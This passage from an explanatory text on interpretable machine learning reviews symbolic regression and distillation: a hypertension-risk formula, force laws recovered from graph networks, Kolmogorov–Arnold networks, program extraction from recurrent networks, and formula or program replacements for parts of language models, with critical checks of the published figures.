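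Nobody had told the program to look at calcium. La Cava and colleagues checked the records and found that patients with resistant hypertension were more likely to have had a high calcium reading. They suggest that diuretics, a common treatment, had raised these patients' calcium, or that some had an overactive parathyroid gland, which is associated with high blood pressure. Another possibility is that the rule may partly detect patients whose doctors order more tests, because the highest of many readings tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The rule could then fail in a hospital with different testing habits.

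A reader can also see that the formula has no term for heart failure or kidney disease, although the physicians excluded patients who had developed either one first. The formula wrongly flagged some of these patients, while a longer logistic regression used related inputs to lower their scores. The formula's thresholds are also awkward. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* argues that clinicians need to compare a model's cut-points with medical guidelines, but no doctor uses 128.6. La Cava and colleagues suggest rounding it to 130.

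Clinicians reviewed charts for the study and helped design and interpret the models. The research team itself concluded that the formula is "clinically intuitive". The team did not report a test in which other doctors predicted the formula's output or identified its mistakes, so the study does not show whether the formula would help a busy doctor overrule a wrong flag.

Two years later, Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (*Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, 2025) used the same patients to test short programs written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. After each attempt, the model was shown examples of patients its program had misclassified. The final program, with its constants tuned by a numerical routine, had an AUPRC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for FEAT's formula and 0.90 for a random forest. The program had 59 nodes and FEAT's formula had 44.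 The formula's size was 11 in the earlier study, but the new measure counted every operation and constant.

The program is easy to read, so a reader can notice and question a surprising rule. More than five high readings on two types of drug lower the predicted risk by 0.16. GPT-4o had written the rule to raise the risk by 0.1, but tuning reversed it. There may be a good reason, since the definition of resistance starts at three types. Reading the program did not reveal that it was less accurate for women than for men. Because sex is not among its inputs, the team found this only by comparing its accuracy across groups, as Krishnan would recommend.

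The follow-up also printed FEAT's formula as computer code. The code starts every patient at −3.96, adds the points in the table and converts the total to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A patient who meets all five conditions and has no variation in visits ends up at −0.37, a probability of 0.41. The published cut-off is 0.40, and a standard deviation of 0.07 visits would put even this patient below it. As printed, the formula would flag almost nobody, yet in training it found 82 per cent of the patients with the condition. The starting value may be wrong, or FEAT may rescale its inputs before it applies the coefficients. A wrong starting value would not affect AUPRC or AUROC, which depend only on how the formula ranks patients. Anyone with a calculator can find the mismatch in a few minutes, which would be impossible with a forest of 119,760 nodes. But a hospital that copied the formula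 without checking it would be using a different model from the one the researchers tested, even though it could read every term.

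## Formulas fitted to a trained neural network

Even when a neural network predicts better than any formula, a user can try to get a formula out of it by symbolic distillation. They train the network, then run symbolic regression on the inputs and outputs of the whole network or one of its parts. The search works as before, but it fits formulas to the network's outputs instead of measurements. These outputs have no measurement noise, and the user can generate more of them for any input.

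The resulting formula can replace the network or describe it. A replacement makes the predictions itself, so it is a transparent model, and users can test it on new measurements. If the network still makes the predictions, the formula is a post-hoc explanation, which can be unfaithful. It should then be judged by how closely it matches the network, including the network's mistakes. Suppose a network trained on the first half hour of the cooling coffee predicts 5 °C after two hours. Newton's law, which gives 21 °C, would be an excellent replacement for this network, but it would describe the network poorly because it doesn't reproduce the error.

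*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which studies ways of combining several language models, uses formulas only to describe a small neural network's predictions. It fits them to the predictions for 196 items, not to the true outcomes, and bases no claim about accuracy on them. It repeats the search for a formula 50 times to see which parts recur.

A formula that looks wrong can be useful for understanding the network it was fitted to. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a model predicted the paths of planets accurately, but symbolic regression on its predictions of force produced a nonsensical law. The formula is worthless as an account of gravity, but it is evidence that the model's accurate orbits did not come from anything like Newton's mechanics.

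### Forces inside a graph network

The best-known success of symbolic distillation comes from physics. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel one another. They then trained a graph neural network, a network that works on objects and the links between them, to predict each particle's acceleration. It consists of two smaller networks, f and g:

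message from particle j to particle i = f(properties of i, properties of j)

acceleration of i = g(properties of i, sum of the messages to i)

This structure resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which forces between pairs add up to a net force, and dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration. But the training data doesn't label the messages as forces. In the standard version, each message has 100 numbers, with no restriction on what they represent.

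Cranmer and colleagues therefore restricted the messages. One version limits each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three. Another keeps all 100 numbers but adds a penalty proportional to their absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero. A third penalises the information that the messages carry.

Mathematically, we can expect a narrow message to encode forces. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, applying g to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying g to each message and adding the results, so g is linear in the messages. If a message also has no more numbers than a force has components, g can be inverted, so each number in the message must be a fixed weighted sum of the force's components.

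The table covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The R² column measures how well mixtures of the true force components reproduce the messages.

| Version of the network | R² | Force laws recovered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 numbers | 0.00–0.04 | 0 |
| Two or three numbers | 0.95–1.00 | 8 |
| Penalty on size | 0.98–1.00 for six, under 0.01 for two | 6 |
| Penalty on information | 0.19–0.88 | 4 |

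This difference would not have shown up in the prediction error. For springs in two dimensions, the first three versions had almost the same error (0.047, 0.046 and 0.045), although the standard network's messages were almost unrelated to the forces.

To find the laws, Cranmer and colleagues recorded the most variable number in the message for 5,000 pairs of particles and fitted a formula to it. For the two-dimensional springs they got

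1.36·Δy + 0.60·Δx − (0.60·Δx + 1.37·Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles and r is the distance along the straight line. Apart from rounding, this is (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/r), a mixture of the two components of a spring force that vanishes at r = 1, the spring's natural length. A reader has to know to expect a mixture before the law becomes visible.

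The network also makes the search much smaller. If f and g each have a billion candidate formulas, a search for both at once covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches cover two billion formulas in total. Eureqa, applied directly to the raw data for six particles, returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the universe is around each of 215,854 simulated halos. With the penalty on size, only one of the 100 numbers in the message varied noticeably. Formulas fitted to the two parts of the network combined into

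δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃·M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆·dⱼ)^C₇)

Here δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, and the sum runs over neighbouring halos with masses Mⱼ at distances dⱼ. The researchers refitted the seven constants to the original data because errors had built up over the two rounds of fitting. The mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula.

Cranmer and colleagues left most of the interpretation to later work, but some of it can be read from the constants. The exponent C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight is nearly constant up to a certain distance and falls sharply beyond it. This resembles the hand-designed formula, which adds up all the mass within a fixed radius. But with the same neighbours, the new formula predicts a lower density for a heavier halo, while the hand-designed one predicts a higher density.

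To test extrapolation, the researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, retrained the network on the rest and repeated the distillation. They obtained a formula of the same form and fitted its constants to the remaining halos.

| Model | Mean error, training data | Mean error, densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network within the training range but much more accurate outside it. This result comes from one split of one dataset, but it supports replacing the network with the formula. It also means that the formula describes the network poorly for dense halos, since a faithful copy would have made the same errors as the network.

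Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) found a similar pattern in a chaotic system using SymTorch, a program that replaces parts of a network with formulas found by PySR. The original network did best on the single trajectory it had trained on, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new trajectories.

### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are designed to make such formulas easier to extract. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced them and reported better accuracy and interpretability than ordinary networks on small scientific tasks. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each unit adds its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the sum. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and the units only add. Each curve is usually a weighted sum of fixed, bump-shaped functions, and training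 adjusts the weights (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

The name comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication of positive numbers is an example, because

x·y = e^(ln x + ln y)

A KAN can therefore multiply two inputs by passing each through a logarithm-shaped curve, adding the results, and passing the sum through an exponential curve. The user can plot each curve and replace it with a named function, and once every curve is replaced, the network is a formula. *Baseflow identification via explainable AI with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024), an application to river flow, describes the usual way to choose each function, which is to compare the curve with candidates such as powers, roots, logarithms and sines and take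 the one with the highest R².

*SW-KAN* (2026) calls the models this approach produces interpretable "rather than merely post-hoc explainable". This is true of the learned curves, because the model uses them to compute its predictions. But replacing the curves with named functions creates a new model, which may predict differently and needs to be tested separately.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, object that the curves in an accurate KAN need not match simple named functions. Even a close match can be ambiguous. For x between 1 and 2, a suitably scaled and shifted square root reproduces ln x with an R² of 0.998, although the two functions behave very differently near zero. A small variation in the learned curve could therefore affect which function is chosen.

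The combination of curves may also be hard to read. Another KAN could compute the same product as ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and few readers would recognise multiplication in either version at first sight. According to *SW-KAN*, the later KAN 2.0 adds units that multiply. A KAN with one layer is a generalised additive model, but a second layer puts curves inside other curves. A network with five inputs, five middle units and one output has 30 curves, and a reader who understands each of them may still be unable to say what the network does.

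### Programs from small recurrent networks

A short program can express exactly what some networks compute. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts such programs from recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing what it computes. Next, it checks whether the network's memory takes only discrete values that could represent bits or whole numbers. If so, MIPS can write the network as a table of inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a short formula for the table.

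For the addition of two binary numbers, the memory values fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. With s and t as the next digits of the two numbers, the program it found is

output = 1 if carry + s + t is odd, and 0 otherwise

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the carrying method children learn at school. The researchers also used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Testing the network on examples could not have proved that the network does the same.

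MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extracting the program rather than from training. Twelve of the solved tasks were easy, requiring the program only to recall or add up the last few numbers. MIPS could add numbers modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no short formula matched it. Other networks, such as those that had to find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities rather than discrete values.

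A correct program can still be unreadable. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with lines such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480", where x is the new number and the other letters are stored values. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs give the same answers, so they would score the same on a test of fidelity.

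Researchers have since extended the approach to small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple programs from transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, when the transformers also worked on longer inputs than those in training. *Weights to Code* (2026) designs a transformer with small, isolated parts so that PySR can find exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. Neither result shows that a language model trained on general text contains programs this simple.

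### Formulas for parts of language models

The easiest thing to distil from a language model is its behaviour on one narrow task. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to convert temperatures and do other simple sums, then fitted formulas to its answers. For conversion from Celsius (x) to Fahrenheit, the selected formula was

1/((x − 168.86)·(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79

As printed, the selected formula converts 30 °C to 32 °F instead of 86 °F. The researchers write that the model got most answers right and that the correct formula was also on the Pareto front. Unless it contains a misprint, the selected formula therefore cannot describe the model faithfully. Checking only whether the formula is short would not reveal the problem.

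Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked inside the models instead. They found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on circular dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the dial with ten steps, moving 5 steps forward from 7 gives 2, the last digit of 12. The researchers argue that the models add numbers roughly this way.

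"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" looks most closely at GPT-J, which correctly answers 80.5 per cent of additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers selected 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and fitted the input of each with a sum of linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b, where a and b are the numbers being added. When they put the fitted values into the model and held the other neurons at their averages, the model performed about 75 per cent as well as it did with the selected neurons' actual values. The researchers chose the form of the formula in advance, so this was ordinary regression rather than a symbolic search. Each neuron's formula has 27 constants, which makes about 124,000 in all, so readers can understand the form the formulas share but not the full set.

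Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the dials for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b. The dials also explained some other tasks less well, including multiplication by 1.5.

### Replacing whole layers

Tan and colleagues replaced whole layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly to make it faster. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. Each of Qwen's 28 MLP layers takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for PySR, so the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight, then fitted one formula to each output.

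They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next word. A perplexity of 10.8 is like guessing among about 11 equally likely words. They started with the layers that did the least damage.

| MLP layers replaced | Formulas | Real layers with the same compression | Layers simply removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
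| 4 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 17.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 69.5 | 51.6 |

Removing the most dispensable layer raises perplexity by 0.57 (last column), and replacing it with formulas raises it by 0.44. By this measure, the formulas recover only about a fifth of what the layer contributes.

Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the damage. The third column supports this except in the model's second layer, where compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and compression with formulas raised it by 1,982. Their own figures also show that Llama-3.2-1B is faster and has lower perplexity than the versions with six or seven replaced layers, so those versions do not belong on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity, where the researchers place them.

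### Programs for attention

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced parts of attention with short Python programs. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers gave examples of these weights to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, which wrote programs to predict them from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

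Each program's score is its overlap with the head's real weights, calculated by dividing the sum of the smaller weight at each position by the sum of the larger. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. The best program for each head scored an average of 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, though the paper's appendix gives only 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. For nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads in GPT-2 mostly attend to the first word, which a very simple program can imitate.

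Replacing a quarter of the heads' weights with programs raised perplexity on simple children's stories by as little as 16 per cent. Scores on six question-answering tests held up until programs replaced 30 to 40 per cent. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. Their control experiment makes that doubtful, because deleting the same heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama affected the test scores about as little, until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were deleted. A program that replaces a dispensable head can pass this test without capturing anything important. The stronger evidence comes from heads further down the list, where the programs did better than deletion.

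The programs also describe only which words a head attends to. The network still computes what information the head takes from those words, and all the MLP layers are unchanged.

### What stands in the way of the rest

Researchers have so far mostly replaced the parts that matter least, because they start with the layers whose replacement does the least damage or the heads that are easiest to imitate. For a substantial share of the heads, even the best program has an overlap below 60 per cent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) likewise found that simple rules approximate some features of attention reasonably well, but that others are hard to describe concisely. Errors also build up when several replacements operate together, since researchers fit each one separately.

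A deeper difficulty is that a part of a language model may not compute a complete function by itself. Tan and colleagues warn that an unconstrained network can spread one function over several components, so a formula for any one of them describes only a fragment. For example, the graph network with 100-number messages predicted well although its messages did not correspond to forces. Cranmer and colleagues could fix this by narrowing the messages because they knew that forces act between pairs and add up. Nobody has a comparable theory of what the parts of a language model should compute.

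Even if formulas replaced all 28 of Qwen's MLP layers, the model might still not be understandable. Tan and colleagues' method would produce 224 formulas, each with up to 32 inputs, and every input is a mixture of 1,536 unnamed internal numbers.
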